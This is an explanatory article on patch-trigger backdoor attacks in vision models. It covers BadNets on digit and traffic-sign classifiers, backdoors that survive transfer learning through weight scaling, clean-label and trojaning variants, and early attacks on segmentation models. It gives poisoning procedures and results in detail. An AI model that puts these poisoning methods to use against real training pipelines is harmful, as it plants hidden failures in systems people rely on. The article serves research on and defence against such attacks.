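# Patch-trigger backdoors in vision models, from image classifiers to pixel-level prediction

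## Background: classifiers, pixel-level models and backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In computer vision the trigger is often a patch, a small visible shape or picture, such as a sticker, that covers part of the image. An attacker typically plants the backdoor by adding training images that carry the patch and a false label. The trained model then handles ordinary images correctly but gives the attacker's chosen output when the patch is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this on image classifiers in *BadNets* (2017), and since 2021 other researchers have extended the attack to models that label every pixel of an image.

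A classifier outputs one label per image, so that label is all an attacker can falsify. Pixel-level models make a prediction for each pixel, which lets an attacker falsify some predictions and leave the rest unchanged.

### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a function $F_\Theta$ with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\Theta$. It takes an image $x$ and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class it knows. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability:

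$$\hat{z}(x) = \arg\max_{m} F_\Theta(x)_m$$

Training starts from $S$ images $x_i$ with known labels $z_i$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a prediction lies from its label, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "speed limit". The loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if the photograph is labelled "stop sign", and −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, if it is labelled "speed limit". In the second case, training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of "speed limit". The algorithm cannot tell whether a label is true, because the label is its only information about the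 correct class.

Finding the exact minimum of the training loss is impractical for a large network, so training finds a good approximation. Users then judge the model by its accuracy on a validation set of labelled images that they kept out of training. A backdoored model can pass this check because the validation images do not contain the trigger.

### Semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, car or sky. It is one kind of dense prediction, in which a model predicts a value for every pixel. Other kinds predict depth or crowd density. In the notation of *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the input is an image of $H \times W$ pixels with three colour values each. The correct answer is a label map $y$, a grid of the same height and width in which each entry is one of $K$ classes. The model produces $K$ probabilities at each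 pixel, written $c_{i,j,k}$, and picks the class with the highest probability.

The loss is the classifier's loss taken at each pixel and averaged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} \ln c_{i,j,\,y_{i,j}}$$

Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) established this way of training in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. They took existing classifiers, changed the final layers to output a grid of scores instead of a single list, and enlarged the grid to the size of the image. Their loss is a sum with one term per pixel, and dividing it by $HW$ only changes its scale. If an attacker relabels 5 per cent of the pixels in a label map, the other 95 per cent of the terms still train the model to give the correct answer.

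Researchers commonly divide the classes into two groups. Object classes contain countable things with a definite shape, such as cars and people. Background classes, also called stuff, contain unbounded regions such as road, grass or sky.

Four public datasets recur in this research:

- PASCAL VOC, from an annual competition that ended in 2012, has 20 object classes and treats everything else as background; Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, count 2,913 segmented images for training and validation.
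- Cityscapes, by Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, has 5,000 finely labelled street images, mostly from German cities, 2,975 of them for training, and scores 19 classes.
- ADE20K, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, covers everyday scenes indoors and out, with 20,210 training images and a 150-class benchmark.
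- BDD100K, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, is a collection of 100,000 driving videos from the United States, by day and night and in varied weather, with pixel labels for 10,000 images.

Segmentation papers usually report accuracy as mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, let TP be the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number of pixels of that class that it misses. The class scores

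$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

and mIoU is the average over classes. Take a street scene of twelve pixels containing sky (S), road (R) and a car (C) two pixels wide:

```
truth         prediction
S S S S       S S S S
R C C R       R C R R
R R R R       R R R R
```

The model has labelled one of the car's two pixels as road.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
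| Road | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The mean is about 0.79, although eleven of the twelve pixels are right. If the model labels both car pixels as road, the car's IoU falls to 0 and the road's to 6/8, and the mean drops to 0.58. The drop is smaller on real benchmarks because they average over more classes. On Cityscapes, which has 19, missing every pixel of one class lowers the mean by at most about five points out of a hundred, plus a little for the class those pixels are wrongly assigned to.

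Benchmarks count the pixels over the whole test set and skip those that annotators marked as void. Cordts and colleagues note that this favours large objects, so one nearby car can outweigh many distant ones. Fine outlines also have little effect on the score. Long and colleagues shrank correct label maps eightfold, enlarged them again, and still measured a mean of 96.4 out of 100. Scores from different datasets are not comparable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same model architecture, trained without a backdoor, scored 0.77 on Cityscapes and 0.61 on BDD100K.

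### Context aggregation

A pixel's colour alone does not determine its class, since a grey pixel could belong to a road, a wall or the roof of a car. Even a whole object can be ambiguous. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) shows an early segmentation network labelling a boat on a river as a car because of its shape. Segmentation models therefore use the surrounding regions of the image when they classify a pixel, which is called context aggregation. This can also allow a patch to change the predicted class of pixels it does not cover.

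How far that influence can reach depends first on the receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a given output. In a convolutional network, each layer computes each of its values from a small window of the layer below, often three by three. Each three-by-three layer widens the receptive field by one pixel on each side, so 24 of them give a field 49 pixels wide.

Pixels inside the field do not count equally. A central pixel can affect the output along many paths through the layers, a pixel at the edge along very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured influence as the change in the output for a small change in an input pixel. For a simplified network of $n$ layers with equal weights and windows of width $k$, they proved that influence falls off as a bell curve with standard deviation

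$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For the 24-layer example, that is 4 pixels, against a theoretical reach of 24 in each direction. Using four times as many layers would only double it. Real networks are more complex, and Luo and colleagues found that skipping pixels or spacing out the windows widens the effective field considerably. But in a plain stack of convolutions, a distant patch would have very little influence.

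Designers of segmentation models have worked to overcome this limit. Three families of models appear often in the backdoor literature, and each addresses the limit in a different way.

PSPNet, by Zhao and colleagues, divides the grid of internal features into 1×1, 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 regions, averages the features within each region, and appends these averages to the local features at every position. On ADE20K, this raised mIoU from 37.2 to 41.7 per cent. A single average over the whole image raised it to 40.1 per cent, so the simplest form of scene context provided most of the gain.

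DeepLab spreads out the windows. Its atrous, or dilated, convolution reads inputs that lie $r$ steps apart instead of neighbouring ones:

$$y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r \cdot k]\, w[k]$$

Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*, run three such filters in parallel with $r$ = 6, 12 and 18 on a feature grid 16 times coarser than the image. At $r$ = 18, neighbouring inputs to the filter are 288 image pixels apart. When $r$ approaches the size of the grid, most of the filter falls outside the image, so their DeepLabv3 model also includes an average over the whole image.

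SegFormer, by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SegFormer*, uses attention, the mechanism behind transformer networks. For each position the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers; stacked over all positions they form the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. The output is

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^\top$ compares each position's query with every position's key, the softmax turns the results into weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. Distance does not enter the formula. In practice Xie and colleagues found that the early layers of SegFormer draw mostly on nearby positions and the last ones on the whole scene, while a later DeepLab version had a fairly small effective field even at its deepest stage.

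So in all of these designs, a patch in the corner of an image can influence the prediction at every pixel, though that influence may be weak. A patch that covers one per cent of the image supplies only one per cent of the positions in a plain average. A backdoor will work far from the patch only if training makes the features at the patch strong enough to change the predictions there.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

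The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. A rate of 10 per cent on Cityscapes means about 298 of the 2,975 training images. In segmentation, the attacker also chooses a victim class, whose pixels the model should mislabel, and a target class, whose label those pixels should get. To make the model label cars as road, the attacker adds the patch to a street image and changes the car pixels in its label map to road. The sky, pavement and pedestrians keep their correct labels.

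Training on the mixture minimises two sums at once, one over the clean images $D_c$ and one over the triggered images $D_t$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x^t,y^t)\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x^t),y^t\big)$$

The first sum trains the network to produce correct maps, and the second trains it to produce the attacker's maps. A network with enough capacity can do both because the patch distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. Researchers therefore report at least the clean accuracy (performance on images without the trigger) and the attack success rate (the share of attacked images or pixels that get the attacker's output).

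A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. To make an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches for a change to the input that exploits the model's existing weaknesses. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a pattern, such as a yellow square, and the model learns to respond to it during training. The pattern need not have any special effect on an honestly trained model.

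Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "bugs in non-malicious models". They expect backdoors to remain possible even if a defence eliminates adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular features of an input and respond to them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that combine the two, requiring both a poisoned model and a specially computed change to the input when the model is used.

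### Two kinds of attacker

Studies of backdoors differ in how much they let the attacker control, and most fall under one of two threat models.

In the weaker setting, the attacker supplies only some of the training data. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the task but has no access to the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure, and who can alter a small share of the images and their label maps. This is plausible because labelling is slow, which is a strong reason to use labels made by somebody else. Annotating and checking a finely labelled Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average, and over 7,500 hours for the full set. The images may also come from strangers, as in BDD100K, where tens of thousands of drivers uploaded the videos.

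Checking such data is hard because label maps that nobody has tampered with also contain errors. When the annotator of ADE20K relabelled 61 images after six months, only 82.4 per cent of the pixels got the same class as before. A person looking at the image would still notice a car labelled as road, but a count of disagreeing pixels would not distinguish it from ordinary annotation errors.

The stronger attacker controls training or publishes the finished model. Gu and colleagues consider a user who sends a network design to an outside company for training, and another who downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. The attacker may add any data, change any training setting or write the parameters by hand. But the model must have the architecture the user expects and reach the accuracy the user demands on validation images the attacker has never seen.

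An attack that only requires altering the training data is more worrying than one that requires control of training, because attackers with either kind of access can carry it out. But it also leaves more evidence. A victim of data poisoning still has the altered images and can search them, whereas someone who downloads a finished model may have only its parameters. Abbasi and colleagues warn that if the attacker edited the parameters directly, there may be no trace in the training data, and the backdoor can survive further training by the user.

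## The 2017 BadNets attack on image classifiers

In the first scenario of *BadNets*, the attacker is the outside company that trains a network $F$ for the user. Gu and colleagues assume that the user does not fully trust the company, so she tests the returned model on a private validation set $D_{\text{valid}}$ and accepts it only if its accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ reaches a threshold $a^*$. The threshold might come from a service contract or from the accuracy of a simpler model she trained herself.

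The attacker returns parameters $\Theta^{\text{adv}}$ in place of the honestly trained $\Theta^*$, with two goals. The model must pass the user's test:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta^{\text{adv}}}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

It must also give the attacker's output on images that contain the trigger. Let $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$ if image $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $l(x)$ be the class that the attacker wants for it. Then for every $x$ with $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$,

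$$\arg\max_m F_{\Theta^{\text{adv}}}(x)_m = l(x) \neq \arg\max_m F_{\Theta^*}(x)_m$$

The inequality on the right excludes images that an honestly trained model would have assigned to the attacker's target class anyway. Later definitions of the attack success rate differ on this point. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, count only test images whose true class is not the target. Abbasi and colleagues average over all test images, so a good model without a backdoor would already score about 10 per cent on a test set with ten equally common classes.

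The attacker can choose a different $l(x)$ for each kind of image. Gu and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the output this way, and untargeted if any wrong output is enough.

An attacker who was free to change the architecture could add a second network that looks for the trigger, and a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is there. Because the user fixes the architecture, the whole behaviour has to fit into the weights of the ordinary network instead, and Gu and colleagues set out to test whether training could put it there. Their method has three steps:

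1. Pick a random sample of the training images, equal to a fraction $p$ of the set.
2. Copy each of them, add the trigger to the copy and give the copy the attacker's label.
3. Add the copies to the training set and train the network on the mixture.

The originals stay in the set with their true labels. The network therefore trains on the same picture under two labels, and only the trigger differs between the two versions. The copies make up $p/(1+p)$ of the enlarged set, or half when $p = 1$.

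In some runs, the training error did not fall until Gu and colleagues changed the step size and batch size. Unlike a company that trains the model, someone who only supplies data cannot make these changes, so the experiments do not by themselves establish that poisoning the data is enough to plant a backdoor.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Trained on clean data, it classified 99.5 per cent of the digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean image could activate the backdoor by accident. This also makes MNIST an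 easy case, because a bright pixel there is never part of a digit.

The single-target attack makes a network label triggered images of one digit $i$ as another digit $j$. The researchers tried all 90 combinations with the single-pixel trigger. The journal version that Gu and colleagues published in 2019 reports error rates on clean images between 0.45 and 0.67 per cent for the 90 models. The worst was 0.17 points above the honest network's 0.50 per cent, so a user would have no reason to reject any of them. On triggered images, any label other than the attacker's counts as an error, so a low error rate means the attack works. The highest of the 90 rates was 0.09 per cent, for an attack that turned 1 into 5.

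In the all-to-all attack, every triggered digit $i$ gets the label $i+1$. The network still has to recognise the digit to give the next one, so its output depends on both the digit and the trigger. The average error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was 0.56 per cent. The average error on clean images was 0.48 per cent, slightly lower than that of a network trained without the backdoor. The digit 9 had the highest error on triggered images, 0.99 per cent, and the same error on clean ones. For the digit 6, both figures were 0.73 per cent. Many of the failures on triggered images were therefore probably digits that the network misclassifies with or without the trigger.

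The all-to-all experiment is the closest in the paper to what an attack on a segmentation model requires. To turn cars into road and leave everything else unchanged, the model must still interpret the scene correctly while the patch is present. The experiment showed that a small network could combine a trigger with normal recognition in this way, though only for one label per image.

Gu and colleagues also varied the number of triggered copies in the all-to-all attack on handwritten digits. More copies raised the error on clean images and lowered it on triggered ones, and the attack still worked when the copies made up 10 per cent of the training set. The plot in the journal version has only three points, at 10, 33 and 50 per cent, with all error rates at or below about 1.1 per cent, so it gives little indication of how few images an attacker needs. Turner and colleagues later repeated the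 attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15 per cent of the training set.

Gu and colleagues looked at the filters in the network's first layer to see how it had stored the backdoor. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, and it produces a large value wherever the image resembles the grid. Both the single-pixel model and the pattern model had filters that appeared to detect only the trigger. The researchers took this as a sign that a few units in the deeper layers would also encode the trigger's presence, and they looked for such units in their next experiment.

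### Traffic signs

The second study trained Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on 8,612 images of US traffic signs from a car-mounted camera. Each sign was marked with a box and labeled as one of three broad classes: stop, speed limit or warning. Faster R-CNN has three parts. A convolutional network computes features of the whole image, a second network proposes rectangular regions that may contain an object, and a third classifies each region as a type of sign or as no sign.

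Gu and colleagues used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They placed the trigger at the bottom of the sign, using the labelled box around the sign to position and scale it. They could not adjust for the sign's angle because the data did not include it. In one set of models, a stop sign with the trigger got the label "speed limit". In the other, any sign with the trigger got a random wrong label. There were six models in total, one for each combination of trigger and attack.

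The results for the stop-sign attack are below. All figures are percentages, and all rows but the last give accuracy on clean images.

| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Reported average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs classified as speed limit | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

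The paper's introduction reports a drop in clean accuracy of less than 1 per cent. This holds for the yellow square, which lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points, and for the flower, which raised it slightly, but not for the bomb, which lowered it by 2.9 points. All three models became worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, by 5.4 points for the yellow square, 12.0 for the bomb and 3.6 for the flower. The reported averages do not weight the three classes equally, presumably because some signs are more common than others. With equal weights, the yellow-square model would average 88.0 per cent, 1.7 points below the model trained without a backdoor.

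Accuracy fell on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, and this may not be a coincidence. When Turner and colleagues put a trigger on every training image of one class, their model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. A milder form of this effect could explain the drop for speed-limit signs, since many of the training images with that label were stop signs with a sticker. A user who checked accuracy for each class would have been more likely to notice the model with the bomb trigger than one who checked only the average.

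The random-label attack with the yellow square reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3 per cent. On the baseline model, trained without the backdoor, the same sticker reduced accuracy only from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent, by covering part of the sign, so most of the loss came from the backdoor. The paper gives no baseline results on triggered images for the stop-sign attack. However, the baseline model recognised 81.3 per cent of stop signs with a yellow square, so it can have classified at most 18.7 per cent of them as speed limits, against 90.3 per cent for the backdoored model. The random-label attack reduced accuracy on clean images by 3.6 points, more than the stop-sign attack did, though Gu and colleagues describe the drop as marginal.

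The BadNets researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. This was the first demonstration of a backdoor in a traffic-sign model using a physical object. It shows that a trigger pasted digitally into training images can carry over to a real sticker, but one photograph of one sign cannot show how often this would happen at other distances or in other light.

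The researchers found no first-layer filters in these models that served only to detect the trigger. They suggest that the stickers appear at too many sizes and angles for a single small filter to detect, and that the network builds its detector over several layers. But in the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was in the image. The remaining neurons behaved the same with or without it.

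Unlike a classifier, Faster R-CNN returns a list of boxes for each image, each with a position, a size and a class. The attack changed only the class. The attacker's training data kept the correct box around each sign, and the sticker lay inside the box whose label it changed. An attacker could also have removed boxes. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, used detectors from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. Some triggers in these detectors delete one box or all boxes of a class, and others change their labels. *BadNets* left open whether a patch could change the output for an object it does not touch, and what a false label should look like when the label itself has a shape.

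### Retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, which means adapting a trained model to a new task. In this second scenario, a user downloads the backdoored US traffic-sign model and adapts it to Swedish signs using only clean images. The user keeps the convolutional layers, increases the number of output classes from three to five, and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch.

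The attacker cannot easily choose the new model's output, because the retrained layers contain no link between the trigger and any particular Swedish class. The attack counts as successful if the model's accuracy is normal on clean signs and low on triggered ones.

| | Clean Swedish signs | Triggered Swedish signs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from the honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Adapted from the backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |

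The backdoored model was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on clean Swedish signs than the model without the backdoor, so the user would prefer it. Adding the trigger sticker lowered its accuracy by 13.3 points, though perhaps 2.5 of those would have been lost without the backdoor, judging by the other model's results. The neurons that had detected the sticker on US signs also activated when it appeared on Swedish ones. Accuracy probably fell because these neurons were mostly inactive during retraining, so the new layers never learned to ignore them.

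To strengthen the effect, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights that feed into these neurons by a factor $k$ before releasing the US model. In the journal version they scale the biases as well, which are constants that each neuron adds to its input. The activation function of this layer is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For a neuron with weights $w$, bias $b$ and input $a$, and for any positive $k$,

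$$\max\big(0,\; k(w \cdot a + b)\big) = k \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot a + b)$$

so the neuron's output is exactly $k$ times as large whenever it is active, and stays at zero otherwise. The user then adapts the altered model as before.

| $k$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
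| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by 15.5 points across the values of $k$, so at least some of these neurons must respond to ordinary Swedish signs too. If they were all inactive on clean images, multiplying their output would not affect the user's training, and clean accuracy would stay about the same for every $k$. The backdoor neurons are therefore less distinct from the rest than they appeared on the US images.

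These figures do not support the paper's summary. The abstract gives the average drop in accuracy after transfer as 25 per cent, but without strengthening it was 13.3 points. For $k = 20$, the text reports a drop of 3 per cent on clean images and more than 25 per cent on triggered ones. The second figure is correct relative to the honest model, which reached 70.2 per cent on the triggered images, compared with 45.1 per cent for the backdoored model. But clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than the honest model's and 6.6 points lower than at $k = 1$. The 3-point figure matches only the drop from $k = 10$ to $k = 20$. The journal version repeats both claims. An attacker would arguably do better with $k = 10$, where clean accuracy was only 1.4 points below the honest model's and the trigger still lowered accuracy by 21.6 points.

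This attack matters only if users download models from places where an attacker could replace them. In 2017 a popular source was the Caffe Model Zoo, a public list of trained networks. Some entries came with a hash, a short code computed from the file and used to detect changes to it. One widely used network had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. By the time of the journal version, 20 of the 27 entries that the researchers could check for a hash had none. They also examined Keras, a software library that downloads models automatically. When they replaced the expected hash with zeros, Keras still accepted the file because of a bug, which they reported.

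*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes an attack that lets the attacker control the output even after transfer learning. The attacker guesses a class that the user will want to add, such as a particular person in a face-recognition system. The attacker adds this class to the original model, trains a backdoor for it, and then removes the class from the final layer. The model still associates the trigger with the internal features of the class. When the user later trains the model to recognise that class, her clean data reconnects those features to an output and activates the backdoor. The attacker can then make the model predict that class, rather than just lower its accuracy, but only if the guess was right.

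### New triggers and correct labels, 2017 to 2020

In *BadNets*, the attacker controls training, uses a conspicuous patch and gives the poisoned images plainly false labels. Over the next three years, other researchers designed attacks that dropped these conditions one at a time.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, removed the attacker's control of training. Their attacker knows neither the model nor the other training images and can only add a small number of examples. They tested this on face recognition, with about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. To make the trigger hard to see, they blended a picture $k$ into the whole image $x$:

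$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the trigger faint. The attacker can use a low value in the training data, where somebody might inspect the images, and a higher one when using the backdoor. With random noise at $\alpha = 0.2$ in training, 115 poisoned images (about 0.02 per cent of the data) gave a success rate of 97 per cent when the attacker then used $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 54 per cent at $\alpha = 0.2$.

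A trigger that covers the whole image is hard to use in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also pasted pictures of glasses onto the faces. These are patch triggers in the sense of *BadNets*, and the attack's success depended heavily on which glasses they used. When the glasses were faint in the training images and fully visible in the test, 57 training examples gave a success rate above 90 per cent with medium-sized purple sunglasses, but 7 per cent with large black-framed glasses. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

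Their physical test was more thorough than the single photograph of a stop sign in *BadNets*. The researchers photographed five people from five angles, wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses. Digitally edited training images alone did not make the attack work, so the attacker also had to add real photographs of other people wearing the glasses. With 20 such photographs and 20 edited images, two of the five people could activate the sunglasses backdoor from every angle. The other three still failed some of the time, even with 200 poisoned images. Moving from a digital trigger to a physical one was harder for faces than the *BadNets* result had suggested.

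Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse of the Swedish experiment. They took a face-recognition network whose first 37 layers others had trained on clean data, and trained only the last layer on poisoned data. With a faint cartoon picture as the trigger, the attack now took 1,154 poisoned images to reach a 93 per cent success rate. With random noise, it took just 11 to reach almost 100 per cent. Clean early layers therefore protect against some triggers but can make others easier to plant.

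*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who has a trained model but none of its training data. An arbitrary logo has a small effect on many neurons, and retraining the model to amplify all these effects enough to change the output would also disturb its normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues therefore use the model to design the patch. They fix the patch's outline, such as the shape of a logo, and select an internal neuron that the pixels inside the outline can strongly influence. They then adjust those pixels step by step to make the neuron as active as possible, raising its value from 0.1 to 10 in their example.

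To replace the missing training data, the attacker starts from an average face and, for each person, adjusts it until the model identifies it as that person with high confidence. Most of the resulting images do not look like the person, but they work as training examples. The attacker then retrains the model's later layers on these images with and without the patch. Across five networks, which also included speech and text models, the attack succeeded on 96.6 per cent of triggered inputs from the original data and raised the error on clean inputs by 2.35 percentage points. The attack takes minutes to hours, while the original training may take weeks. However, the patch depends on one particular model, whereas a *BadNets* patch can be any picture.

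The attack also depended on false labels. A person will notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit", and even a simple filter helps find such mistakes. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images and used it to rank 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how poorly their labels fitted. Of the 100 images poisoned with the *BadNets* method, about 20 were among the 300 that fitted worst.

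A clean-label attack avoids mislabelled images by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works with an ordinary patch. Even when they put the patch on a quarter of the images in the target class, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognise a bird without using the patch, so training does little to make it rely on the patch.

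Their solution was to make the bird harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they altered each image $x$ with label $y$ to increase the loss of a separate, already trained classifier $f_\theta$, within a limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \leq \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y)$$

The altered image is an adversarial example, used here during training instead of against a finished model. It still looks like a bird to a person, but its usual features no longer clearly indicate that class to the network, so the network learns the trigger instead. With 75 such images, the attack's success rate passed 50 per cent for half of the classes. Keeping the labels correct made the attack less effective, since the same number of mislabelled images is enough for a very effective one.

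The same experiments showed that a patch in one fixed corner became almost useless when training images were randomly flipped and cropped, because the patch was often cut off or in the wrong place. Most training programs make these changes to give the network more varied images. When Turner and colleagues put a copy of the patch in all four corners, flipping and cropping made the attack stronger.

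Other clean-label methods followed. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) sorts them by whether they use an especially strong pattern, give images of different classes similar internal features in the network, or weaken the features that normally identify the class, as Turner and colleagues did. An early strong-pattern attack changed a single pixel, as in *BadNets*, but in every training image of the target class. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash kept the patch out of the training data. Their poisoned images have correct labels, and the attacker reveals the patch only when using the backdoor, at any position in the image. According to Abbasi and colleagues, by 2020 researchers were also using reflections as triggers and using networks to generate a different trigger for each image.

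Most clean-label attacks required the attacker to train or optimise something first. *Checkerboard* (2026) uses a pattern computed from a formula, so it needs neither a substitute model nor access to the data. It outperforms earlier clean-label attacks that limit the size of the change to the image.

### BadNets as a baseline

Researchers still routinely test with the original attack despite these newer ones. Abbasi and colleagues call it the canonical demonstration of a patch trigger. To test a detection method, Hossain and Oates trained 225 digit classifiers to label a 0 as a 9 whenever a white square of four by four pixels appeared in the corner. These models averaged 98.85 per cent accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.02 per cent for 225 models without a backdoor, and the attack success rate was 99.92 per cent. Such results are easy to reproduce because the attacker does not have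 to optimise a trigger, train a second model or know the victim's architecture. Two studies that use the method on different networks are therefore running nearly the same attack.

Patches also remain relevant outside the laboratory, which is why Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) chose *BadNets* and the attack by Liu and colleagues as their main test cases in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*. A faint pattern on a printed road sign may be lost to the camera when distance, angle or light changes, while a solid sticker is more likely to remain visible. These changes can affect patches too, and Abbasi and colleagues cite studies in which the success of physical triggers depended on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

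BadNets is so simple that it is a weak test of a defence. Abbasi and colleagues point out that many defences that work against an identical patch in every image fail when the trigger changes from image to image. BadNets is still a natural first attack to try on a new kind of model. Its three steps don't require the label to be a single class, and in 2021 researchers applied them to segmentation by changing the label map instead.

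## 2021: the first backdoors in semantic segmentation

An attacker who uses the BadNets method to poison segmentation data has to falsify a label map instead of a single label. Li, Li and colleagues first did this in their 2021 workshop paper, *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models*, which compares two ways of writing the false map. The attacker can give every triggered image the same map, taken from an unrelated photograph, or can keep each image's own map and relabel only the pixels of certain classes. Later papers call the work HBA (hidden backdoor attack) or FGBA (fine-grained backdoor attack).

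Li and colleagues assume the weaker kind of attacker, who can only alter training data. The triggered images replace the originals, unlike in *BadNets*, so the network never trains on the same image with both a correct and a false segmentation map.

The experiments used ADE20K and three models: DeepLabv3 and DenseASPP, which use atrous convolutions, and DANet, which uses attention.

### One road scene for every image

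Giving every triggered image the same label map is the literal equivalent of a single-target BadNets attack. Li and colleagues picked a road scene at random from the dataset and made its label map the target for every triggered image, so a bedroom with the trigger would get the label map of a street. The trigger was a black line eight pixels wide, which replaced the pixels under it. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a line at the top of every image.

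All figures below are percentages. The last three rows compare the output on triggered images with the road map.

| | DeepLabv3 | DenseASPP | DANet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean mIoU, honest model | 35.3 | 37.3 | 38.3 |
| Clean mIoU, backdoored model | 34.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Pixels matching the road map, honest model | 8.9 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Pixels matching the road map, backdoored model (ASR) | 96.9 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
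| mIoU with the road map, backdoored model | 78.5 | 90.1 | 79.8 |

The backdoored models reproduced most of the street and lost at most half a point of mIoU on clean images. Their mIoU with the road map was lower than the share of matching pixels, probably because they missed some small classes, and mIoU weights all classes equally.

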